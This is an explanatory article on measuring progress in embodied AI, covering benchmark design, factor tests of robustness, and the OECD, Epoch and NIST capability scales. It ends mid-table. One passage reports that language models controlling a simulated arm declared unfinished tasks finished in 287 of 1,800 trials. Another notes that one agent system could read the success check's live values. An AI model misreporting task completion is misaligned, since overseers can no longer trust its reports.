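# Measuring progress in robotic and embodied AI: varied conditions, transfer from simulation to reality, and work in different media

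## What a benchmark for embodied AI consists of

Embodied AI is the branch of AI concerned with systems that sense and act through a body. The body may be a robot arm bolted to a table, a humanoid, a drone or an underwater vehicle. It may also exist only inside a simulator, a program that computes how objects move and collide and draws the pictures a camera would take. Researchers call the particular body, with its joints, sensors and grippers, the embodiment. The policy is the program or trained model that turns sensor readings into movements. A trial (called an "episode" or "rollout" in many papers) is one attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or time-out. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot reaches the stated end condition.

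Researchers now run two kinds of system on the same tests. A vision-language-action model learns from recordings of robots at work, often steered by a person, and maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 are examples. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested both models in simulated kitchens, on a benchmark of 365 household tasks. The other kind is a general-purpose language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, built for text and images rather than for robots. It receives camera images and replies with code or commands that ordinary software carries out. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) gave six such models control of a simulated arm on LIBERO-10, a set of ten manipulation tasks. None of the models was trained for the tasks, and the best, OpenAI's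 GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 44 of 100 trials.

### The parts of a test

*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an embodied benchmark as a combination of environments, physical rules, task templates, success conditions and evaluation scripts. Unlike a benchmark for image recognition, it cannot be a fixed file of pictures and right answers, because what the robot sees next depends on what it has just done.

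The RoboCasa365 task closest to putting a mug in a dishwasher rack is LoadDishwasher, in which the robot must pick up the items on the counter, place them in the dishwasher and close the door. The best policy that Nasiriany and colleagues trained, a version of GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 47% of trials. The table compares the rules for those trials with the rules of the LIBERO-10 test.

| Part | LoadDishwasher, Nasiriany and colleagues | LIBERO-10, Espinola and colleagues |
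|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Ten simulated kitchens | The first 10 of 50 fixed states per task |
| Sensors | Three cameras (256 × 256 pixels); positions of base, arm and gripper | Two cameras (256 × 256 pixels); 12 numbers for arm and gripper |
| Controls | 12 numbers, 20 times a second | One target position per model call, which software turns into 20 small movements a second |
| End condition | Items inside, door closed | The benchmark's own check for each task |
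| Limit | Set task by task | 80 model calls or 900 control steps, plus a spending cap |
| Trials | 30 per task | 10 per task for each model setting |
| Scoring | Success or failure | Success or failure |

**Starting states.** A starting state specifies where the mug stands, which way its handle points, whether the rack is already out and what else is on the counter. In a simulator, a fixed random seed reproduces each arrangement exactly. In the real-robot procedure that *Memory Without Curation* (2026) describes, an operator resets and randomises the scene before every trial. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) instead used the same set of starting states for every method it compared, with a camera to match each state almost to the pixel. The mug's condition also matters. In Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, a simulated household benchmark, a mug may be clean, dirty or full of coffee, so the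 same instruction can call for different actions.

**Sensors and controls.** AsgardBench supplies ready-made actions such as "pickup" and "clean", so it tests whether a model revises its plan when the images contradict it, but not whether it can handle the physical difficulty of grasping. The LIBERO-10 test includes that difficulty, along with the quirks of the software between the model and the arm. On average, the arm moved only about 64 to 72% of the distance the models commanded, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 44% reflects both the model and that software.

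The information a benchmark lets an agent use can matter as much as the movements it allows. Espinola and colleagues hid the success signal, and 287 of their 1,800 trials ended with a model declaring an unfinished task finished. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), on an agent system for RoboCasa365, lists the source code of the success check and its live values among the information available during a trial. An agent that can read those values can check directly whether the task is finished, so its score is not comparable with that of a policy that has only cameras.

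**End condition.** An end condition such as "in the rack" can be read in several ways. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) counts an object as placed only if it rests stably and the robot has let go of it. For its dish-washing task, *Universal Manipulation Interface* requires the plate to be clean and standing vertically in the rack. When the wording is loose, observers can disagree about whether the robot succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two judged it a failure and the third a success.

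The result of a trial also depends on when success is checked. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a trial as successful if the condition holds at any point during the trial. *HELP* (2026), which tests a real robot putting a beaker of liquid in a refrigerator, fails any trial with a drop or a spill, even if the robot recovers. A robot that drops the mug, picks it up and puts it on the rack would pass under the *SOLE-R1* rule but fail under the *HELP* rule.

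*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), an influential benchmark from Stanford, tries to make end conditions exact. It uses 100 household activities from the American Time Use Survey. Annotators wrote each activity as two sets of logical statements, one true at the start and one required at the end. In the lunch-packing example, the water and a basket start on the counter, and the hamburger and apple start in the refrigerator. The activity is complete when the water, hamburger and apple are in the basket and the basket is on the counter. The statements don't specify the order of the steps or the arrangement in the basket, so any solution that meets the end conditions counts.

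On the 12 simplest activities, with realistic sensing and movement, policies trained with the learning methods of the time made none of the required statements true. The successor benchmark, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), kept the original benchmark's method and extended it to 1,000 activities in 50 scenes.

**Limits, trials and scoring.** At 20 steps a second, the 900-step limit on LIBERO-10 allows 45 seconds of arm movement. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 43 of 100 trials, one point behind GPT-6 Astra. But 41 of Gemini 4 Argon's trials ended because it hit a cap on calls, spending or output, compared with three of GPT-6 Astra's. With higher caps, Gemini 4 Argon might well have finished ahead.

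Budgets also limit the number of trials. One hundred trials of GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort cost $709, and on real robots 10 or 20 trials per task are common. With so few trials, chance can strongly affect the results. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that the difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. The same caution applies to LoadDishwasher, where *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 54% over 50 trials for a newer model, compared with the earlier 47% over 30 trials.

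Scoring is usually all or nothing, but some tests give partial credit. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), for example, awards 0.2 for picking up a plate and 0.4 for getting it as far as the dish rack.

### A success rate is an average over conditions

If $s_i$ is 1 when trial $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the success rate over $N$ trials is

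$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

Each trial takes place in some condition $c$: a particular kitchen, mug, camera position and light. Let $p(c)$ be the policy's chance of success in that condition, and $D(c)$ the share of trials that the testers run in it. The success rate to expect is then

$$S(D) = \sum_{c} D(c)\,p(c).$$

The policy determines $p$. The people who design the test choose $D$.

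Suppose a policy always succeeds when the mug stands alone on the counter, but only 20% of the time when the mug is wedged among other dishes. If seven of every eight trials use the lone mug, the expected score is 0.875 × 100% + 0.125 × 20% = 90%. If one in eight does, the expected score is 0.125 × 100% + 0.875 × 20% = 30%. The policy is the same in both tests, so either score is hard to interpret unless the testers report how often each arrangement appears.

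Real results show spreads of the same size. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28 of 30 trials (93%) on the three LIBERO-10 tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket, and in 16 of 70 (23%) on the other seven. It never managed to put two mugs on two plates. Its overall success rate of 44% depends on the benchmark's mix of three basket tasks and seven others. In RoboCasa365, the average success rate over 50 tasks was 51.1%, but the rates for individual tasks ranged from 0% for fetching toasted bread to 93% for switching on a kettle.

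Changing the test conditions can change a score even when the tasks stay the same. When Nasiriany and colleagues randomly shifted the cameras from their usual positions, the success rate on 16 multi-step tasks fell from 40.6% to 28.8%. The unaltered setting is the nominal condition, the camera position is the factor under test, and the loss of 11.8 percentage points is the generalisation gap. Even the 40.6% was measured on a favourable distribution, because the policy had trained on 500 human demonstrations of each task in the same ten kitchens.

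Some recent tests are designed to compare how policies perform under different conditions. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) runs the same policies in matching layouts with and without a mirror. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) reports one score on its benchmark's 50 official starting states per task and another on 1,000 newly drawn ones. A policy that had become good only at the official states would score lower on the new ones.

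But no description of the conditions is complete. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four carefully matched starting states. After the laboratory was reorganised, they tested the policy again from the same four states, and it failed all eight trials. They suspect that something in the surroundings had changed. Matching the starting states made it easier to tell such a change from an unlucky choice of shirt positions.

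### Why a demonstration is not a measurement

In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's humanoid robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions, which the company says involved no human intervention. The announcement doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out. The article adds that the dishes are plastic and that it is unclear how the robot would perform in a differently arranged kitchen. Figure's earlier post, *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, has a heading for key results but no numbers under it.

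A video of this sort shows that the robot can do the task at least once, in that room, on that day, but not how often it succeeds. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the makers film $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one usable take is $1-(1-p)^k$. For a policy that works one time in ten, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of a usable take.

A longer clip is more informative. If each of 61 actions succeeded 95% of the time and any failure ended the run, about one in 23 attempts would be completed, so a successful take is some evidence that the individual actions are fairly reliable. This evidence is weak without the number of attempts, and weaker still because Figure's robot can recover from some errors.

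Viewers also can't tell from footage alone who is controlling a robot. In October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal*'s Joanna Stern watched Neo, a humanoid robot from 1X Technologies, load a dishwasher. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her disclosure that a person was steering it through a virtual-reality headset. According to DroneXL (2025), Neo took five minutes to load three items and did nothing autonomously during the test.

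Nasiriany and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm in a real kitchen, giving each 20 trials at moving two items from the sink to a dish rack. The policy trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 55% of trials, and the one trained on both real demonstrations and simulated data succeeded in 65%. Any of the 11 successes behind the 55% might have made a good video, but the 55% is a measurement because it also counts the nine failures.

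### How tests get harder

A tester can make the mug task harder by changing what the robot sees, with dimmer light, a different camera angle or an unfamiliar mug, while the required motion stays nearly the same. The tester can also add distance or time pressure, by putting the mug in the next room or setting a deadline for loading a whole sinkful. Changing the medium, meaning the air, water or ground the robot works in or on, changes the physics of movement. A drone has to hold its position in moving air while it reaches, and a legged robot may have to cross loose sand.

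Format means whether information reaches the system as text, images or speech. It can affect results greatly even when a task involves no physical difficulty. On AsgardBench, most models more than doubled their success rates when Microsoft's researchers gave them images instead of text descriptions of the scene. This doesn't show whether skill with these formats carries over to controlling a body.

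The remaining step is to transfer a policy from simulated objects, such as a mug, to real ones. The obstacle is the reality gap, the differences between a simulator and the physical world that change how a policy performs. In Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the "North Star" for Domestic Robotics Field* (2021), Srivastava called this transfer "a non-trivial thing" but noted promising results from policies that had made it. The 47% for loading a dishwasher is a simulated score, and only trials with real dishes can show how well it predicts performance in a kitchen.

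## Scales that rank robots by the conditions they can handle

The 47% success rate for loading a simulated dishwasher describes one policy in ten kitchens. A government that wants to know which jobs robots could soon do needs a broader description, and several organisations have tried to provide one by ranking the conditions in which robots can work. A recent example is the AI Capability Indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The indicators compare AI with human abilities in nine domains, such as language and creativity. The three domains directly relevant to robots are vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (combining sensing, movement and decisions to carry out tasks independently).

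The OECD released the indicators on 3 June 2025 as a beta version. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Each scale has five levels, ranging from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to everything a human can do in the scale's domain (level 5).

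### Five levels of manipulation, vision and robotic intelligence

The table condenses the OECD descriptions of the five manipulation levels.

| Level | Clutter | Objects and materials | Time limits | Surroundings | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Rigid, simple shapes that are easy to grip | None mentioned | Fixed; deviations usually cause failure | Moving cereal boxes from pre-taught positions into cases |
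| 2 | Low to moderate | Varied shapes and some pliable materials; elastic or slippery ones remain hard | None | Controlled; objects lie at random within a set region | Putting toy blocks in a container |
| 3 | Moderate, with distracting objects | Reflective, low-friction and delicate materials | Moderate | Some change | Setting a table |
| 4 | Heavy, with some objects hidden | Rigid and soft objects, including ones with moving parts | Tight, but the robot is less efficient than a person | Varying, perhaps with a human confirming decisions | Unloading a dishwasher |
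| 5 | Extreme | Any shape, size or material | Strict, at a skilled person's efficiency | Any | Helping a person dress |

A level 1 robot can repeat a fixed path with very little sensing, because the objects are always in the same place. At level 2 the objects can lie anywhere within a region, so the robot has to find them. At level 3 it also has to pick out the right object among others and cope with objects whose surfaces are hard to see or grip, such as a shiny bowl. Level 4 adds precise placement in tight or hidden spots, and tasks in which the robot must adjust how hard it pushes. Level 5 is partly about speed, but it also includes working smoothly with people and refusing tasks beyond the robot's abilities, which depend more on judgement than on handling objects.

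Level 1 of the vision scale covers systems that do one job in a tightly controlled setting, such as barcode scanners. Level 2 systems tolerate changes in lighting and camera position but remain specialised. Level 3 systems perform several subtasks and cope with variations that their designers knew about, as the vision system of a high-end autonomous car does. Level 4 systems handle large changes in lighting and in the appearance of objects, and they improve from feedback. The example is a kitchen robot that recognises items, finds where to hold them and checks the results. Level 5 systems handle every variation a person might meet, including new ones.

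The levels of the robotic intelligence scale differ mainly in how predictable the surroundings are and how much of the task is specified in advance. Robotic vacuum cleaners are at level 1, in surroundings that the scale treats as static and fully known. Level 2 robots carry out predefined tasks where the layout or the position of objects varies somewhat. Level 3 robots carry out tasks with several loosely defined steps and cope with changes in lighting, weather or types of object. Level 4 robots carry out long tasks in which one choice depends on another, such as cooking with whatever ingredients are available. Level 5 robots can also refine a vague request and refuse one that conflicts with the law or moral guidelines.

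### The ratings and the evidence for them

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts vision at level 3, and manipulation and robotic intelligence at level 2. The ratings describe the best systems as of November 2024, about seven months before the report's release. For manipulation, the typical system the experts had in mind was a robotic arm in a highly controlled factory, and for robotic intelligence, an autonomous delivery robot or an industrial automation system.

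The evidence is much stronger for vision than for the other two domains. For the vision scale, three researchers sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The researchers had chosen applications that already worked fairly reliably, so these proportions don't describe computer vision as a whole. The sample better supports the narrower conclusion that level 3 was the highest level with robust systems. The researchers also rated 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, using the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o.

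For manipulation, the OECD relied on 11 benchmark tasks, all of which included work at the lower levels. It found no benchmark that comprehensively covered level 4 or 5. If a robot had reached level 4 in 2024, no standard test could have confirmed it, and experts would have had to judge from the available trials and demonstrations. The OECD based its rating for robotic intelligence on a literature review, workshops and interviews.

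The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of two priorities for that year. But its project page *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, which lists publications up to 26 May 2026, shows no revised ratings. The newest item is a measure of how exposed different occupations are to AI, which compares the capability levels with what each occupation requires (OECD, 2026). The OECD does not intend the measure as a forecast of job losses, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

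### Five stages from research to deployment

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, started from tasks instead of abilities. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) defined 14 tasks in industry, households and navigation and looked for the best robot at each, whatever its shape. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether the robot still works with new objects or in new places. They assigned each task to one of five stages.

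| Stage | Meaning | Tasks at this stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability | Handling packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
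| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots work commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking varied items in warehouses; navigating underwater |

Warehouse picking is the only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks to reach production. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage pods at close to human speed, and calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain in interviews that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. The figure doesn't come from published trials, but continued commercial use makes it plausible.

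Cable insertion shows how much a task's rating depends on how the task is defined. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and says they work at human speed with 99% reliability. But Rivière and Denain defined the task as connecting three kinds of cable inside a cramped PC case so that the computer boots. No robot had attempted that, so they rated the task "significant limits in lab". If they had defined it as plugging connectors into battery packs on a production line, they might have rated it two or three stages higher on the same evidence.

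Furniture assembly was further behind. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks of a single type while a person drove all the screws, and the final plank had purpose-built handles.

Laundry was closer to real use. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Rivière and Denain still rated laundry only "validated in lab" because no company had deployed a robot for the full range of basic clothes.

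Their most general finding is that developers rarely demonstrate transfer. Most of the robots they reviewed had extra training for a particular task in a particular setting, and they advise readers not to assume transfer unless someone has shown it. Among household tasks, the main exceptions were laundry and tidying, because Physical Intelligence had run its models in homes that were not in the training data. A lack of transfer matters less in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange the building around the robot, than in a home, where new pans or a moved table can cause trouble.

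### Separate scores for mission, environment and independence

An older framework avoids putting all the conditions into one rank. From 2003 to 2007, a working group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held 17 workshops on how to describe the autonomy of unmanned vehicles on land, in the air and in water. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the result. Elena Messina later wrote the manipulation scale for the OECD.

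ALFUS has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and the system's independence from human help. Huang and colleagues explain the choice with the example of a washing machine. It needs no human help during a cycle, so a scale that measured only independence would put it near the top. But it would be odd to call it highly autonomous, because its task is simple and the inside of the drum hardly varies.

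The group proposed reference points from 0 to 10 on each axis. For human independence, a person interacts with the system for 66 to 95% of the time at level 1, for 36 to 65% at level 4 and for 6 to 35% at level 7. At level 10 the interaction approaches zero. For the environment, they suggested comparing the choices open to a robot with the choices that would serve its task:

$$E = \frac{\text{number of possible choices}}{\text{number of correct choices}} .$$

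In a flat, empty field every direction is acceptable, so $E = 1$. If only one of four routes leads out of a building, $E = 4$, and if no route does, $E$ is infinite. The ratio does not capture some kinds of difficulty. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, even though the tunnel may be much harder to get through. The group therefore proposed a separate grade for physical difficulty, based for example on how much wider a bridge is than the vehicle crossing it.

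Much of the framework remained unfinished. The document leaves several scales "to be defined", and the group had not settled whether scores for different kinds of machine were comparable. For example, a large ground vehicle can cross wide ditches but not narrow bridges, while a small one can cross the bridges but not the ditches, so which one handles the more complex environment depends on the route.

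The group also considered combining the three scores into one number, but thought the result would probably be too simple. In one example, three designs score (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence, so each totals 15. The second design does simple work with little help, while the third carries out complex missions but only in easy surroundings. For a rescue team working in a collapsed building, the third would be a poor choice despite its equal total. Hui-Min Huang, who led the workshops, still held this view in later comments to NIST, writing in *Feedback on the initial draft of the AI Risk Management Framework* that the three aspects "must be considered together".

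### A dishwasher robot on each scale

Suppose a robot loads plates, bowls and glasses into a dishwasher in the kitchen where it trained. It has no deadline, and nobody has tested it elsewhere. Figure's humanoid is a similar case. According to Rivière and Denain, it works roughly 40% slower than a person and handles only larger items, not forks or knives, and Figure has not shown it working in a new kitchen.

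The OECD descriptions of manipulation point to different levels for different parts of the job:

| Condition | What the robot does | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Picks a dish from among others in the sink | 3 |
| Materials | Handles smooth, shiny plates and glasses | 3 |
| Placement | Stands plates upright in narrow slots | 4 |
| Time limits | Works without a deadline | 2 |
| Surroundings | Works in one familiar kitchen | 2 |

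Under the OECD overview's rule, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of a level to be rated at that level. Three of the five conditions here reach level 3 or higher, so the robot rates level 3, provided it succeeds often enough to count as reliable. Going by the typical tasks alone might give level 4, where "unloading a dishwasher" appears, while requiring the robot to meet every condition would give level 2. If the owner laid the dishes out neatly beside the sink, the robot would no longer have shown that it could deal with clutter. Only two conditions would then reach level 3, and the rating would drop to 2.

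On the vision scale, success in a single kitchen with steady lighting would support level 2 at most, because nobody has tried the robot with different dishes or in a wider range of conditions. On the robotic intelligence scale, the robot would also be around level 2, because it performs a predefined task in partly structured surroundings.

Epoch's stages partly measure whether a task has found a suitable workplace. Rivière and Denain's definition of cleaning a kitchen includes loading the dishwasher, putting clean items away and removing debris from surfaces. They placed the whole task at "significant limits in lab", but thought dishwasher loading alone was approaching "validated in lab". If a canteen bought a dishwasher-loading robot and used it every day in the kitchen where it trained, that narrower task could move up to pilot deployment, even though the robot had learned nothing new.

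ALFUS scores would separate these issues. The robot might get about 4 for its mission, 1 for its environment and, if a person only told it when to start, 8 for independence. These numbers are rough because the reference points for vehicles don't fit kitchens well, but the low environment score identifies the robot's weakness. If the robot later worked equally well in unfamiliar kitchens, its environment score would rise, but its independence score would fall if it needed a remote operator to keep stepping in there.

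### Problems with a single level

The dishwasher robot fits parts of three levels because each level bundles several conditions that need not improve together. This also causes a problem when the OECD rates the whole field. Its description of the method says that AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, although an individual system may lack some of them. The overview says only "most aspects". If all aspects are required, one weak condition could hold the rating at 2 for years while robots improved in every other respect. The rating could rise to 3 under the looser wording even if robots still failed at tasks with deadlines.

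Huang and colleagues faced a similar choice when they combined detailed scores within an axis. They usually favoured a weighted average, but recognised that the lowest score is sometimes a better guide. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out complex manoeuvres on its own, however good its planning is. The same reasoning applies to a kitchen robot that can place a plate precisely but can't find it in dim light. For conditions that depend less on each other, such as speed and the ability to handle soft materials, taking the minimum would discard useful information. Tests that change one factor at a time can help identify which conditions limit a robot.

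Levels are also ranks with no unit, so level 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as level 2, and the step from 2 to 3 may be much smaller or larger than the step from 3 to 4. A rating of 2 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that robots are 40% of the way to human ability. The OECD points out that its experts put the steps AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels, which is partly why all nine domains came out at level 2 or 3.

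Averages of ranks can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose robot A is at level 3 in both vision and manipulation, while robot B is at level 4 in vision and level 1 in manipulation. A's average is 3 and B's is 2.5, so A seems better. If we relabel the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, A's average becomes 4 and B's becomes 4.5, so B is ahead even though neither robot has changed. Any index built from the levels, including one that measures the gap between AI and the needs of an occupation, depends on an assumption about the size of the steps.

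Expert judgements of what robots can do also go out of date quickly. The designer of one set of household challenges for robots chose tasks that seemed to require a sense of touch or better hands, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots managed such tasks within months, and in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer admits to having "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. But Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success rate on the challenges at around 52%, so their level on a scale that requires consistent performance would not necessarily have changed.

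The manipulation rating may need to change. Amazon's Vulcan selects items from packed storage pods, handles both fragile and rigid goods and works at close to human speed, which fits much of the description of level 3. The case is debatable because Vulcan also has a very limited range of movement and operates in an area without people. The rating is based on the state of the art in November 2024, so it doesn't account for robots that improved or entered service later. Rivière and Denain's verdicts will also become outdated, but they are easier to correct because each one concerns a specific task and comes with the evidence behind it. A new result on furniture assembly, for example, would change only one of the 14 entries.

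The OECD has a reasonable reply to these objections. Benchmark scores on their own mean little to people outside the field, and even researchers often can't tell how a score relates to real-world work. An education minister can do more with "robots can set a table but can't reliably unload a dishwasher" than with a success rate of 28.8% on 16 simulated tasks with shifted cameras. Human abilities also change slowly, so a scale tied to them can stay in use after the best AI systems score too high on a particular benchmark for it to separate them.

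This is a good argument for describing progress in human terms, but it doesn't require a single number for each domain. A summary could give the overall level and the conditions that limit it, for example "level 2, limited by deadlines and unfamiliar surroundings". That would be nearly as easy to read, and a policymaker could see from it that a warehouse job may be at risk sooner than a similar job in people's homes.

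Better tests would also help. The OECD planned a 2026 workshop to identify levels that lack adequate benchmarks, with work on new tests to begin in 2027. Levels 4 and 5 of the manipulation scale are obvious candidates for new tests.

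## Changing one condition at a time: lighting, camera position, background and objects

A factor test can show which condition lowers a robot's performance, which a single level can't. The tester keeps the policy and the task the same, changes one feature of the scene, and measures how far the success rate falls.

### How a factor test works

Suppose the task is to put a mug on a rack and the factor is camera position. The tester first runs trials in the unaltered, nominal condition and records the success rate $S_0$. The tester then moves the camera, leaves everything else alone, and repeats the trials from the same starting states to get $S_f$. The generalisation gap for that factor is

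$$G_f = S_0 - S_f .$$

If the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 nominal trials and 11 of 20 with the camera moved, its success rate falls from 90% to 55%, a gap of 35 percentage points. The tester puts the camera back before testing another factor so that the next gap doesn't combine the effects of both changes.

Some benchmarks divide the gap by $S_0$ to get a relative loss, and this can change which policy looks more robust. A policy whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 points, or a third of its successes, while one that falls from 30% to 10% loses 20 points, or two-thirds of its successes. A policy that rarely succeeds under nominal conditions can't have a large gap, so the gap is hard to interpret without the nominal rate.

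Each gap also carries the chance error of two measurements. With $n$ trials in each condition, its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{S_0(1-S_0)}{n} + \frac{S_f(1-S_f)}{n}} .$$

In the mug example this is 13 points, so the true gap is plausibly between about 10 and 60 points. Twenty trials are enough to suggest that the camera matters, but too few to measure how much.

### From The Colosseum to LIBERO-Plus

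*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of this kind. It is a simulated benchmark with 20 tasks and 14 factors to vary, including the colour, texture and size of objects, the colour of the light, the position of the cameras, distracting objects on the table, friction and mass. Each policy trains on 100 demonstrations per task without any of these changes, then attempts 25 trials for each task and factor. The leaderboard ranks policies by their relative loss in performance.

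Changing one factor typically reduced the successes of the policies of the time by 30 to 50%, and changing all of them together reduced successes by at least 75%. Distracting objects, the colour of the target object and lighting had the largest effects. Two policies that converted depth images into a three-dimensional model of the scene still performed well from new camera positions, because the model looks much the same from any position. They performed worse when colours changed, because they still relied on colour.

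In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to vision-language-action models. They varied seven factors in LIBERO, the simulated suite that includes the LIBERO-10 tasks, to produce 10,030 altered tasks. The best models already scored above 95% on the original suite. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models in their main analysis. The first two are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, with and without a camera on the robot's wrist.

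| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT, wrist camera | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| External camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
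| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |

These models' scores differ by three points on the original benchmark but by more than 40 when the camera is moved. Someone choosing between them using only the original benchmark would miss their largest difference.

The two benchmarks give different results for which factors matter most, partly because they change the factors by different amounts. The Colosseum moves its cameras by up to about 10 centimetres along each axis and turns them by about three degrees. LIBERO-Plus can double the camera's distance from the scene or swing it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees.

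Several suites have followed. LIBERO-PRO, also from October 2025, aims to distinguish generalisation from memorisation, and *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) extends robustness testing across the kinds of input these models receive. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robotic hands, includes factor tests in its standard scoring. Each task gets 20 trials under nominal conditions and 20 for each of four changes: camera, lighting, physical properties and spatial arrangement. The best policy's average of 24.4% therefore mostly reflects performance under altered conditions.

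Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. In October 2025, the best ready-made model succeeded in 69.6% of the altered tasks. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% for a model that predicts how a scene will change as well as how to move. π0.5 scored about two points lower. The ΔWAM model reached 96.2% when the arm started in a different pose, which had been the hardest change for many of the 2025 models. Camera changes and large rearrangements of objects remained harder.

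Averages can hide which conditions a policy has improved on. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared policies trained with and without a new method by giving both the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks and counting those that only one of them completed. With one underlying model, the new method alone succeeded on 71 tasks that varied the camera, and the old one alone on 9. With another model, the camera results were nearly even, at 31 to 28, and the main gain was on tasks with different starting poses.

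### A small gap doesn't always mean robustness

Rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest average loss in LIBERO-Plus, but OpenVLA-OFT's loss was small because it largely ignored the instructions, rather than because it understood them well. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object.

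Several models did almost as well with extra objects on the table, but much worse when the target object moved. They seem to have learned where the target usually was. A single "objects" score would have hidden this difference by averaging the two results.

Wrist cameras better explain the small gaps for lighting. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's picture with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success fell nearly to zero. The wrist camera gives a close view of the gripper and the object, and changes in room lighting affect that view less. Success rates fell far more when the light changed for models with only an external camera.

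This suggests checking any small gap by removing or contradicting the information in question and seeing whether the policy's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the factor test has shown that the policy ignores an input it may need on another task.

### Lighting in RoboLab and in the Ego Guidance trials

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict over how well π0.5 copes with changes in lighting. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a realistic simulator to test policies trained on recordings of real robots, so no policy had trained on the test scenes. π0.5 succeeded in only 28.0% of trials on the benchmark's 120 tasks. The tests of individual factors used two easy tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl.

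| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
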